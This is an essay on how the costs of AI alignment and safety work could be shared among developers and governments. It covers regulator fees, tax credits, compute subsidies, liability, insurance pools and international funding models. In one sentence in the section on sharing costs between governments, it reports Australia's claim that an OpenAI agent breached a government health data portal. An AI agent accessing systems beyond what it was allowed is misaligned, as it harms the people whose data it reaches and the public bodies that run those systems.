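Drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, since a 1992 law introduced them. For the year that began in October 2026, an application that includes clinical data costs $4,600,753, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. Companies also pay $416,857 a year for each product on the market. One approved application can cover several products, such as different strengths of a drug, but the company pays for at most five of them (Lachman Consultants' *Get Ready for PDUFA Program Fee Invoices for 2027*, 2026). By law, application fees supply 20% of the fee revenue and annual fees 80%, according to a notice in the Federal Register. The FDA's base estimate of this revenue for the year is about $1.5bn, before adjustments for inflation and other factors (RAPS's *FDA unveils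 FY 2027 user fee rates*).

In return for the fees, the FDA promised to meet review deadlines, and it used the money to hire more reviewers. Reviews that had often taken more than two years in the late 1980s took about one year a decade later. Patients got new drugs sooner, and companies had longer to sell them before the patents ran out.

Industry fees now pay for roughly two thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. Congress must renew the fee programme every five years, and the FDA negotiates its performance targets with the industry before each renewal. The current programme ends in September 2027, according to the FDA's five-year financial plan, *FY 2023*. This arrangement could lead the agency to put the payers' wish for speed above safety. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a review deadline were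 more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their analysis.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges companies for its reviewers' time. Its proposal for the 2026 financial year set a standard rate of $336 an hour, with a reduced rate for companies applying to build advanced reactors. It expected $189.4m from fees for particular services and $630.3m from annual fees, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026). Under the hourly rate, a company pays more if its design takes longer to review. If AI developers were charged this way, one with a clear, well-documented safety case would owe less than one whose model raised many questions.

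Suppose an AI agency cost $100m a year and raised it in the FDA's proportions. A submits five of the year's ten new models and has 20 of the 40 models already on sale, so it pays $50m, or 0.08% of its revenue. D submits one and has four on sale, so it pays $10m. That is 1% of its revenue and as much as its share of the entire research programme. The agency could waive the fee for a small company's first application, as the FDA can. It could also depend less on industry than the FDA does if Congress set the fees permanently and did not let developers negotiate the agency's deadlines.

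### Tax credits and subsidised computing

A government can also pay part of the cost through a tax credit, which lets a company subtract a share of its spending on a certain activity from its tax bill. Two American proposals would use tax credits this way. Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel's *Racing to Safety* (2024) concerns AI that is safe by design, and a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation concerns AI security. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists both among several market-based alternatives to direct regulation.

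In the version of the four-developer example where each further dollar of research is worth less than the last, A pays for $479m of research without a credit, and the others pay nothing. With a 40% credit, a dollar of research costs A 60 cents, so A raises its spending to about $688m. That is the best amount for the four developers together, because the credit rate equals the share of the benefit that goes to A's rivals.

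The credit costs taxpayers $275m, but research grows by only $208m. A's own cost falls from $479m to about $413m because the credit also applies to research A would have done anyway. The extra research is still worth about $800m to society under the example's assumptions. A credit only for spending above the previous year's would cost less, but a company could cut its research one year to earn a larger credit the next.

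A company that makes a loss has no tax bill to reduce, so a tax credit does little for it unless the government pays the credit in cash. B could also relabel ordinary product research as safety research to claim the credit, as it could to meet a minimum spending rule.

A government can give a developer chips for safety experiments only and still end up subsidising a more powerful model. If the developer already uses 50,000 chips for safety and receives another 50,000, it can run its old safety experiments on the new chips and move its own chips to capability research. This problem doesn't arise when the computing power goes to universities and non-profits that don't build frontier models, as with the cloud credits from the Alignment Project.

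### When dearer computing makes AI safer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examine what happens when a government or a cloud company changes the price of computing for developers in a race. Each developer buys computing and divides it between performance and safety. If x is the amount it uses for performance and y the amount for safety, then

performance = g × x^β

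safety = h × y^α / performance^θ

The constants g and h measure how productive the developer is. The exponents β and α measure how quickly performance and safety improve with more computing. The exponent θ measures how much harder a more powerful model is to make safe. It can be negative if safety and performance go together, as they may for self-driving cars, since customers won't buy cars that crash.

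Safety is expressed as odds. A value of 9 means odds of nine to one against a disaster, or a 90% chance that the developer doesn't cause one. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, so the chance of avoiding one altogether is the product of the individual chances. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. Winning safely is worth 1, and a disaster costs every developer something:

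expected payoff = chance of no disaster × chance of winning − chance of disaster × cost of disaster − price × (x + y)

Jensen and colleagues used a computer to find the model's Nash equilibria. For identical developers, dearer computing makes a disaster less likely only if θ × β is greater than α. In other words, computing spent on performance has to damage safety more than the same proportional increase in safety computing improves it. (The paper's introduction words this condition the other way round, but its abstract and equations support this version.)

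This is because a higher price makes developers buy less computing for both safety work and performance. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and two developers each have a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, so the chance that both avoid one is 81%. A tax then leads both to halve their computing without changing how they divide it. If θ is 2, the loss of performance lowers the risk more than the loss of safety work raises it, and the joint chance rises to 86%. If θ is 0.5, the loss of safety work has the larger effect, and the joint chance falls to 78%.

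Nobody has measured θ for frontier models. The paper cites one experiment in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved at a similar rate as language models grew, but those models were from 2022 and much smaller, and the experiment didn't test for catastrophic failures. A general tax on computing could therefore make AI either safer or more dangerous. If the aim is only to raise money, this is a good reason to tax companies' revenue instead.

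### Which developer to subsidise

A government might instead subsidise one developer's computing. In the model, a large enough subsidy can bring the risk of disaster close to zero, because the other developer can hardly compete. The subsidised developer then no longer needs to put most of its computing into performance and can devote a great deal of it to safety. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk, because it intensifies the race without ending it.

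The result for very large subsidies assumes a fixed prize for the winner. If a developer wants a more powerful model for its own sake, it may keep spending on performance after its rival has dropped out. Such subsidies would also create a near-monopoly at public expense, which few competition regulators would welcome.

A smaller subsidy can backfire if it goes to the more cautious developer, which Jensen and colleagues define as the one that believes safety is harder to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the cautious developer is better than helping a rival that thinks safety is trivially easy, but helping the rival may be better if their beliefs differ only somewhat. If every developer can cause a disaster, even a large difference in beliefs doesn't guarantee that the cautious developer is the better choice.

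Caution can also mean that a developer expects to lose more from a disaster. In that case, subsidising the less cautious company is often better in the model. Cheap computing eases the pressure on that company, so it can spend more on safety, and the more cautious company is reluctant to cut its own safety work in response. If the more cautious company gets the subsidy instead, the less cautious one cuts its safety work to keep up, and the more cautious company may not be able to make up for that.

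The best subsidy also depends on differences in skill between developers. Suppose one developer gets twice as much performance as another from the same computing, and the government can halve the price of computing for either one. If higher performance makes safety moderately harder to achieve, the best policy is to subsidise the stronger developer, because a wider lead reduces some of the competitive pressure on it. If it makes safety much harder, the best policy is to subsidise neither.

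These results come from testing many combinations of numbers, mostly with two developers that choose only once, not from mathematical proofs. They are still good reason not to give a company discounted computing just because it seems responsible. The paper suggests studying contracts that offer a discount in return for a promised level of safety. Such a contract would avoid part of the problem if someone could check that the company kept its promise.

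### Liability and the limit of a company's assets

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. It makes a developer count damage to other people as one of its own costs, without requiring a government to decide in advance which precautions the developer should take.

Under a negligence rule, victims must show that the developer took too little care. Courts often judge this by what is normal in the industry, so a developer may escape liability for skipping a test that nobody else runs. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was, which gives it a reason to look for precautions that aren't yet standard.

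Both rules stop working properly when the damage is greater than the company's assets. Suppose D's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that does $20bn of damage to other people. The expected harm is $20m a year, and a safeguard that removes the risk costs $12m a year. D is worth $5bn, so that is the most it can lose:

expected payment = chance of accident × damage or company's assets, whichever is smaller

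D's expected payment is only $5m. It saves $7m a year by going without the safeguard and leaves the public with $15m of expected harm. A could pay the full $20bn, so it would install the safeguard in the same position.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that research on environmental damage has found strong evidence of this effect. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the paper. He doubts that insolvency is the main problem for the largest AI developers, and their finances have since strengthened his case. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026 were more than six times the damage in the example. But no developer could pay for a catastrophe that cost trillions.

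Developers may also expect the government to rescue them. If a company's models are important to the armed forces or the economy, the government may lend it money or give it favourable contracts after an accident, and would probably pay for the emergency response too. The more of this help a company expects, the less reason it has to fear liability.

### What insurance adds

An insurer can make D treat the $20bn accident as a present cost. If the law required D to carry a $20bn policy, a fair premium would be at least $20m a year without the safeguard and almost nothing with it, so D would spend the $12m on the safeguard. By Trout's estimate, insurers appear willing to cover at most about $20bn for any one company across all its policies, so a $20bn accident is close to the largest for which this method could work.

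Insurance gives D a reason to install the safeguard only if the insurer can tell whether it has. If the insurer charges $20m either way, D saves nothing by installing it. D also no longer risks its own $5bn, so it has even less reason to take care than it did without insurance. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers limit it by inspecting their customers, making them pay the first part of any loss, charging careful ones less, and refusing claims from those that break the policy's conditions.

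The evidence on whether insurance reduces harm is mixed. In one American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution has sometimes led companies to pollute more, whereas insurance against large oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced the damage. One likely reason is that insurers can wait and learn from many small claims, but a single large claim could ruin them, so they have more reason to prevent it.

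Trout argues that insurers do most to reduce risk when they cover a few large customers for very large losses. People in the industry told him that policies above roughly $100m get far more attention than smaller ones. Specialised insurers tend to do better because they employ people who understand the technology. He also favours mutual insurers, which belong to their customers, because the owners gain from every accident they prevent. Competition can weaken an insurer's incentive to reduce risk, because if it pays to make a developer safer, another insurer can offer that developer a cheaper policy the next year.

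By the same reasoning, a flat levy does not reward care. The American oil industry pays a fixed charge per barrel into a fund for spills, so a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one. The fund compensates victims but does nothing to prevent spills, and Trout considers such a scheme reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

### How reactor operators share the cost of an accident

The American nuclear industry has a scheme in which an accident at one reactor can cost every operator money. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators must buy $500m of private liability insurance for each site. If an accident does more damage than that, all the operators share the excess:

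charge per reactor = (damage − $500m) / number of reactors, up to about $158m

With 95 reactors in the pool, a $5bn accident would cost about $47m per reactor. The maximum charge would raise about $15bn. If the damage exceeded that, operators could owe up to 5% more, or about $7.9m per reactor, bringing the total to just over $16bn. Congress would then decide whether to provide further relief. These amounts come from NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a fact sheet from July 2025.

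The first layer of insurance was enough to cover the claims from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. When a reactor there partly melted down, insurers had $140m available. They gave evacuated families money for living expenses, reimbursed lost wages and later settled a lawsuit from residents. Their payments came to about $71m, including legal costs, so the other operators owed nothing.

AI developers could share losses in a similar way. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Ben Gil Friedman, 2025) proposes making the industry collectively liable for damage that the responsible company can't pay for. Suppose D causes the $20bn accident and pays $5bn before it goes bankrupt. If the others split the remaining $15bn in proportion to revenue, A owes about $9.1bn, B $4.5bn and C $1.4bn.

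Before any accident, these sums represent expected costs of $9.1m, $4.5m and $1.4m a year. D would need about $7m a year to make the $12m safeguard worthwhile, and A would gain by paying all of it. Shared liability therefore gives a careful company a reason to inspect a careless rival, or even to pay for its precautions. But A might also use D's failings as an excuse to push it out of the market.

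Companies can more easily ignore a charge they may never face than a premium they pay every year. The nuclear industry's history suggests that a possible charge after an accident isn't enough. Congress added the shared charge in 1975, but operators created their mutual insurer and INPO, their self-regulatory body, only after the Three Mile Island accident.

### Why developers don't form a pool by themselves

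Trout thinks AI developers share an interest in their industry's reputation, as nuclear operators do. This doesn't mean they will insure one another voluntarily.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost the four developers $100bn in future profit, an expected loss of $1bn a year. A mutual insurer could halve that chance through inspections and research costing $300m a year. If the four share costs and losses in proportion to revenue, B pays $90m and avoids $150m in expected losses, a gain of $60m. If B stays out and the mutual is 70% as effective without it, B pays nothing and still avoids $105m in expected losses, so it prefers to let the others join without it.

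If the law requires all four to join, they gain $200m a year between them. Compulsory insurance could therefore raise the profits of the companies that have to buy it. But the result depends on how well the mutual works. If its inspections reduced the chance of an accident by only a tenth, they would save $100m and cost $300m.

A voluntary pool would also face the same secrecy and competition law problems as other joint work. Founders who are confident in their own technology tend to think they do not need insurance. A company that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe also has little reason to insure against losses it would never pay.

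Insurers are reluctant too. Trout's conversations with them suggest that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for catastrophic AI risks, at a yearly premium of 6–10% of the maximum payout. They would probably refuse to cover more than about $500m. Ordinary business policies usually exclude acts of war, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so they would not cover some of the worst AI accidents.

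He proposes a law that would cover only a few frontier developers and certain catastrophic risks, but would require at least $2bn of insurance with none of the usual exclusions. A developer could not meet this requirement through an insurer that it owned and that covered only itself, because such an insurer would not assess the risk independently. Developers could first try to form a mutual insurer. If they failed, the government could make existing insurers cover them jointly, probably at a higher price.

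A $2bn policy priced at 6–10% of its maximum payout would cost $120m to $200m a year. That is at most 0.3% of A's revenue but 12–20% of D's. A mutual would probably charge less, since it returns any surplus to its members. The law could also vary the required cover with the scale of a company's activity, which would be fairer to D as long as a small company's model could do only limited damage.

### Risks that insurers can't price or monitor

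Insurers normally set premiums from records of past losses, and there are no such records for an AI catastrophe. Insurers have coped well with some rare events that they anticipated. Nuclear insurance has been stable for decades, and life insurers had planned for pandemics. But insurers were unprepared for the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and for claims from businesses that closed during COVID-19. After the 2001 attacks, many stopped offering affordable cover against terrorism. An AI insurer could face an equally unexpected kind of accident, and developers might then lose their cover when they most needed it.

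Trout replies that governments and markets didn't foresee these events either, and that an insurer with billions at stake would have a strong reason to search for unfamiliar dangers. This is a reasonable argument for giving insurers a role, but a weaker one for relying on their prices, because a premium based on a bad estimate can make a dangerous project look safe.

Monitoring may be even harder. To know whether D's safeguard works, an insurer needs access to D's models and people who can test them, and both are scarce. It would also have to keep up with new models every few months. Cybersecurity insurers have often found it easier to reduce claims than harm. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who drew lessons for AI from that market in 2025, found that insurers hired lawyers who kept damaging information about security failures hidden. An AI insurer could do the same, especially under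 a negligence rule, where hiding a mistake may save it billions. Strict liability would give it less reason to hide mistakes, because victims wouldn't have to prove them.

No insurer can cover human extinction, since nobody would be left to collect. Even a survivable catastrophe could cost far more than $20bn. For losses that private insurers can't cover, Trout has suggested that the government charge developers a premium based on risk and spend the money on safety. This levy would raise money and reward caution, but officials would need to know the risk to set it. If D had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $1tn of damage, a fair premium would be $10m. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the premium would be $1bn, which is all of D's revenue.

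## Sharing the cost between governments

Governments face the same free-rider problem as developers. A country that taxes or restrains its own developers bears the cost, while other countries share the safety benefits and may gain the business. A government can make every developer in its market pay a levy or run a test, but no authority can compel governments in the same way.

The harm crosses borders too. In 2026, Australia said that an agent from OpenAI, an American company, had breached an Australian government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

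### What a country gains by acting alone

Suppose B is the only frontier developer in its country, and the government requires the month of extra tests from the earlier example. B loses $220m, of which $150m goes to rivals abroad, but saves $100m in repairs and lawsuits. Suppose the tests also spare the public $300m of harm, a fifth of it in B's own country. Overall, that country loses $60m, although developers and the public worldwide gain $330m. If every country required the tests, B's loss before savings would fall to $70m, and its country would gain at least $90m overall.

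If all four developers were based in one country, a single national law would cover them all and no business would go abroad. The United States comes closest to this because most frontier developers are American. Its main worry is competition from China.

A levy on sales is easier for one country to impose, because a developer can't avoid it by moving its headquarters.

The incentive to pay for research varies even more between countries. In the four-developer example, each dollar of research returns $1.60 to the developers and $3 to the public. A country that has no developers and receives 2% of the public benefit gets back 6 cents for each dollar spent. A country that hosts developers A and B and receives a fifth of the public benefit gets back $2.04, so it would gain by paying for the whole programme itself.

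### Safety as a global public good

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues wrote *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative with co-authors at Chinese universities and elsewhere. They note that a powerful state, like a large developer, may provide safety for its own reasons. It might, for example, enforce standards that mainly serve its interests. But if each great power decides alone, its choices may also intensify the AI race.

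The paper distinguishes safety from the things that produce it. Everyone benefits from a lower risk of catastrophe, and no country can keep that benefit to itself. But when one project uses computing power or expert staff, less is left for others, and whoever has them can exclude outsiders. A state may also keep a safety tool secret to stay ahead of its rivals, even though sharing it would make everyone safer.

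Governments need to do different things for each of Hirshleifer's three kinds of public good. Where total effort counts, as with common testing standards, many countries have to take part, or developers may move to places with lighter rules, which Blomquist and colleagues call regulatory flight. Where the weakest participant matters most, every country that develops or uses AI needs basic monitoring. A breakthrough that one group could make for everybody requires concentrated resources and a way to distribute the result.

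The paper's main reservation about the term "global public good" is that treating safety as everybody's job makes it easier for the few states that host frontier developers to avoid accountability for it. But leaving safety to those states alone would give the rest of the world no say over risks it shares. Climate negotiators faced a similar conflict and settled on "common but differentiated responsibilities", which left open how much each country should do.

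Governments could treat research costs and implementation costs separately. Every country could contribute to research according to its means, since all of them benefit from the results. States that host frontier developers would still have to make those companies test and secure their models, and could not pay into a fund instead.

Poorer countries also object that safety requirements may slow their use of AI, much as limits on emissions threatened to slow their industrial growth. Blomquist and colleagues doubt that these governments can accept the promise of future abundance as compensation, especially if they have no part in writing the rules.

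Governments, like developers, have reason to hold back safety methods that also make models more capable. The paper suggests that trusted intermediaries could handle the more sensitive ones, including much technical alignment research, which it classes as closely tied to capabilities.

### What governments spend

Official figures are scattered and hard to compare. They mostly cover the public AI safety institutes, whose work goes beyond alignment.

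| | Official figure | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66m a year (about $88m) | AI Security Institute |
| United States | up to $10m for the 2024 financial year | the institute now called CAISI |
| Canada | C$50m over five years (about US$7m a year) | Canadian AI Safety Institute |
| European Union | about €9m, in a 2025 tender | outside technical help for the AI Office |
| Japan | no comparable figure | Japan AI Safety Institute |
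| China | no comparable figure | a network of existing research bodies |

These sums exclude university grants. The US National Science Foundation, for instance, set up a $20m programme on safe machine learning in 2023 with money from Open Philanthropy. China's counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, brings together universities and state-backed laboratories that have their own budgets, and nobody outside them can say how much of that money goes to safety.

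The British institute has more than four fifths of the combined funding of the three national institutes with comparable figures, although no British company competes with the largest American developers. The United States, where most of the largest developers are based, pays about a tenth. The free-rider theory alone would not predict this, since the United States has the most to gain. Britain may be paying partly for influence and early access to models, while American governments have left most of the work to companies.

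*The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) describes how governments turned from shared safety frameworks to national competition in the first half of 2025. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Fox (2025) estimated in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* that companies, donors, universities and governments together spent less than $400m a year on alignment research. He allowed $100m of this for the public institutes. The estimate is rough, uses limited data and predates the large increase in donations expected for 2026.

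### What the network of institutes shares

Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

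Members share methods. In joint exercises, several institutes have run the same tests on the same models in different languages to find out why their results differ. The institutes then don't each have to discover the same problems with a test, and small institutes can use methods they could not have afforded to develop. This free riding is harmless because the British institute loses nothing when Kenya uses a British test.

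The network has no common research budget or rule for dividing costs, so each member pays for its own staff and computing. Membership doesn't give an institute access to an unreleased model that a company has shown to another member. China is not a member.

The *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* announced an intention to deepen cooperation between the two countries' institutes. The Alignment Project went further, since public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia backed the same set of grants, though each government chose its own contribution.

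### CERN and payment by national income

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has divided its costs by formula since 1954. In simplified form, the rule is:

contribution = members' total contributions × own national income / national income of all members

The calculation averages several years of income, so a country's bill changes only gradually after one bad year. CERN's 25 members together pay about 1.2bn Swiss francs a year, and Germany pays about a fifth of that. Each member has one vote on the governing council, whatever it pays.

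CERN favours companies from its member states when it awards contracts, and hires most of its staff from among those states' citizens. But its discoveries are open to everyone, because its founding treaty requires it to publish its results and forbids military work. The United States never became a member, yet it has long had many physicists working there. It paid $531m towards the Large Hadron Collider and its detectors because its scientists wanted to use them.

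The United Nations uses a similar formula for its regular budget, which caps any one country's share at 22% and reduces the shares of poorer countries. If all its members paid for a $1bn alignment programme at current rates, the United States would owe $220m, China about $200m, Japan $69m, the United Kingdom $40m and Canada $25m. The United Kingdom already spends more than twice its share on its own institute, while the American institute's 2024 budget was less than a twentieth of the American share.

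### The Montreal Protocol and payment for extra costs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Poorer countries had done little to cause the damage and didn't want to pay for new factories. In 1990, governments therefore agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. Richer countries pay into it broadly according to the United Nations scale, and it covers the extra costs of poorer ones:

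payment = cost of complying − cost the country would have had anyway

If a refrigerator factory needs $5m of new equipment but would have spent $3m on ordinary replacements, the fund pays the $2m difference. The fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 was $965m. The treaty acknowledges that poorer countries' ability to comply depends on this support, so a rich country that withholds its money weakens its own protection.

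The Montreal Protocol bars its members from trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. A country would stay out if joining cost it $50m and brought it $30m in benefits. A $25m payment from the treaty's fund would leave it $5m better off if it joined. A trade ban that cost outsiders $25m would also persuade it to join, because it would lose $20m by joining and $25m by staying out. However, it would then be worse off than before the treaty existed. The Protocol used both methods, and every member of the United Nations has joined.

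The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade restrictions were essential to this success. It also helped that companies had developed substitutes for the chemicals and that the American government estimated the United States would gain far more than it spent even if it acted alone. The United States, the largest producer, therefore wanted an agreement.

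### Climate finance and promises without shares

In 2009, rich countries promised to raise $100bn a year by 2020 to help poorer ones reduce emissions and adapt to climate change, but they did not set a share for each country. According to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich countries, the total was $83bn in 2020 and first passed $100bn in 2022.

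Even that success depends on how loans are counted. The official total includes them at their full value, although the borrower has to repay them. The charity Oxfam estimated that the real value of the support in 2022 was at most $35bn. When governments agreed on a new target of $300bn a year by 2035, they again didn't set a share for each country, so nobody can show that a particular country has broken the promise.

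| | CERN | Multilateral Fund | Climate finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | all members | richer countries | richer countries as a group |
| Each country's share | set by national income | set broadly by the UN scale | not set |
| Cost of staying out | no vote, fewer contracts and jobs | no trade in the chemicals with members | none built in |
| What outsiders can check | payments | payments and tonnes of chemicals | totals, but not their real value |

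### Would these rules work for AI?

A formula for setting each government's share is the easiest feature to copy. It lets governments see who hasn't paid, and they don't have to argue about shares again every year. But it doesn't give a country a reason to sign, and countries that do sign can still fall behind on their payments.

Governments that share the cost of alignment work could reserve some benefits for members, such as research contracts, places for their scientists and early warnings about dangerous models, while leaving the resulting safety methods free for everyone to use. Fox suggests that countries without frontier developers might contribute in exchange for rights to use frontier models.

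Access to advanced chips could give countries a reason to join an agreement, as trade in chemicals did under the Montreal Protocol. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML supplies the most advanced machines for making them. A group of governments that controlled these supplies could block sales to countries outside the agreement. That would give most countries a strong incentive to join, but it would put little pressure on the United States, which has more control over the supply than any other country.

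The United States uses the existing chip controls to hold back China's AI industry, whatever precautions Chinese companies take. The National reports that a new control of this kind is meeting opposition in the Netherlands, where ASML is based. To reward safety instead, the American government would have to offer China more chips in return for better safeguards, which would weaken its policy of staying ahead of China.

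Compliance is also harder to measure. Inspectors can count tonnes of a chemical and perhaps large collections of chips, but they have no agreed unit for alignment. Developers do not yet have a substitute technique that would make a powerful model reliably safe. For now, governments could verify payments, tests and limits on training more easily than safety itself.

### The Paris call

At a video conference on 9 November 2026, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 politicians, company executives and researchers. It ended with the Paris call for AI safety and security. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists the first signatories:

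- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
- **Non-profit organisations:** AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.

Several participants did not sign. The leaders of the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone attended, as did the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but wallstreet-online's *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen* names none of their countries among the signatories. The list of participants included no official EU representative. BetaKit reported that China, Google and Meta had not signed either.

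The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating models, using the work of the international network, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. The repository would be a public good because Google and Meta could use it without signing, and a country that couldn't afford its own tests could look up the results.

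Governments also promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. If they did, Australia might find it easier to recover the cost of an accident from a foreign developer.

But reports on the call mention no fund, budget or rule for dividing the work. The French presidency's announcement gives no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Each signatory can still hope that another will pay for the tests and maintain the repository. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on risk assessment but stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways.

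### The American-Chinese dialogue

The United States and China agreed to hold a separate dialogue when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the two countries would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

In November, Bessent said the governments also expected to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

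A warning channel is cheap and can help both governments even while they compete. If one country's AI agent accidentally shut down a hospital in the other, a quick explanation could keep the other country from treating it as an attack. But VOA quotes the technology analyst Paul Triolo as saying that each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, and probably employ technical staff to do it.

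The reported terms don't commit either country to paying for research or slowing its developers. In September, Trump said the United States was at least a year ahead and would not slow down. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If the lead is that long, the United States could spend a month on testing without losing it. His argument is stronger against sharing methods that also make models more capable, because China could use those to catch up.

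The Shenzhen meeting came days after the United States tightened its restrictions on technology for China. It produced a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that the modest results in September might be close to the most the relationship allowed.

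### Britain's plans for the G20

The United Kingdom takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in December 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the United Nations in September that he would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" for safe AI development, as NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* reported.

Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when countries agreed on principles and each applied them in its own way. This approach makes agreement easier but leaves each government to pay for its own enforcement. On the same day as Burnham's speech, Trump rejected any global project to regulate AI, according to Respekt's *Británie má v plánu navrhnout globální pravidla pro regulaci AI*. The day before, representatives of more than 20 countries, including Canada, Germany and Australia, had called for more oversight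 and possibly an international regulator under the United Nations.

Burnham hopes to conclude a pact at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, says he will need the United States and China to agree and is likely to begin with private talks instead of a major announcement in Miami in December. One source called the plan a coalition of the willing. Such a coalition could start without the two largest AI powers, but its rules would apply to their developers only when they sell in member countries.

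There is interest in sharing at least the cost of testing. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called in November for greater international cooperation to test new models (Smout and Piper, *UK PM Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI*). As of early December, however, the reports on Britain's plans included neither a sum nor a formula for sharing the cost.

### A joint laboratory or a joint fund

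Fox proposes a Global Alignment Fund that governments would back, at least at first. He considered 11 countries that had set up AI institutes or promised to, and calculated that 1% of their public research spending would increase the world's alignment spending almost tenfold. By his figures, that would be more than $3bn a year. The money could go to research projects or to a "CERN for AI safety", a laboratory that several governments would own together.

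A public laboratory would have some advantages over grants. It could employ the same specialists for years, buy computing power that no university can afford, and study problems whose solutions wouldn't help sell a product. It would also give smaller countries a share in knowledge now held mostly by a few companies. Fox adds that even failure would be useful, because governments would learn that a large, determined effort had not solved alignment.

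Secrecy is a serious obstacle to a jointly funded laboratory. CERN can publish everything because discoveries about particles are unlikely to help anyone carry out an attack. A laboratory that studied the most capable AI models would hold parameters worth stealing and might discover new ways to misuse the models. It would have to withhold some results and limit who could work there, and governments that paid would object if their own scientists were excluded.

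Members would also disagree about control. Under CERN's rule of one vote per country, small states could outvote the government whose companies supplied the models. If votes were proportional to payments, the largest states could run the laboratory for their own benefit. The host country would have extra power whatever the treaty said, because an export-control order like the one that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 could shut out foreign researchers overnight.

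A joint institution like CERN may also be too slow to keep up with AI developers, which release new models within months. CERN's council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and it started in 2008. Matching the developers' scale would also be extremely expensive. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic alone spent several times what CERN receives in contributions in a year on computing for training, research and internal use.

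These objections are much weaker against a fund. The Alignment Project made its first grants about seven months after its launch. A fund can support research that involves no secrets, and governments can keep sensitive work in their own institutes. Contributors would still have to get access to unreleased models separately, by agreement with developers or by law. A joint laboratory makes more sense later and for a narrower purpose, such as giving experts from several countries a secure place to test models together.

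Such a fund could start without the United States and China. On the United Nations scale, the six states that signed the Paris call account for about 9% of contributions, and adding Britain and Japan would bring the total to almost 20%. If these eight paid only their own shares of a $1bn yearly programme, they would raise nearly $200m, more than five times the size of the whole Alignment Project. They could use an assurance contract that takes effect only once countries accounting for, say, 15% of contributions have signed. Japan's share is about 7%, so it would know that the other seven could not reach that threshold without it.
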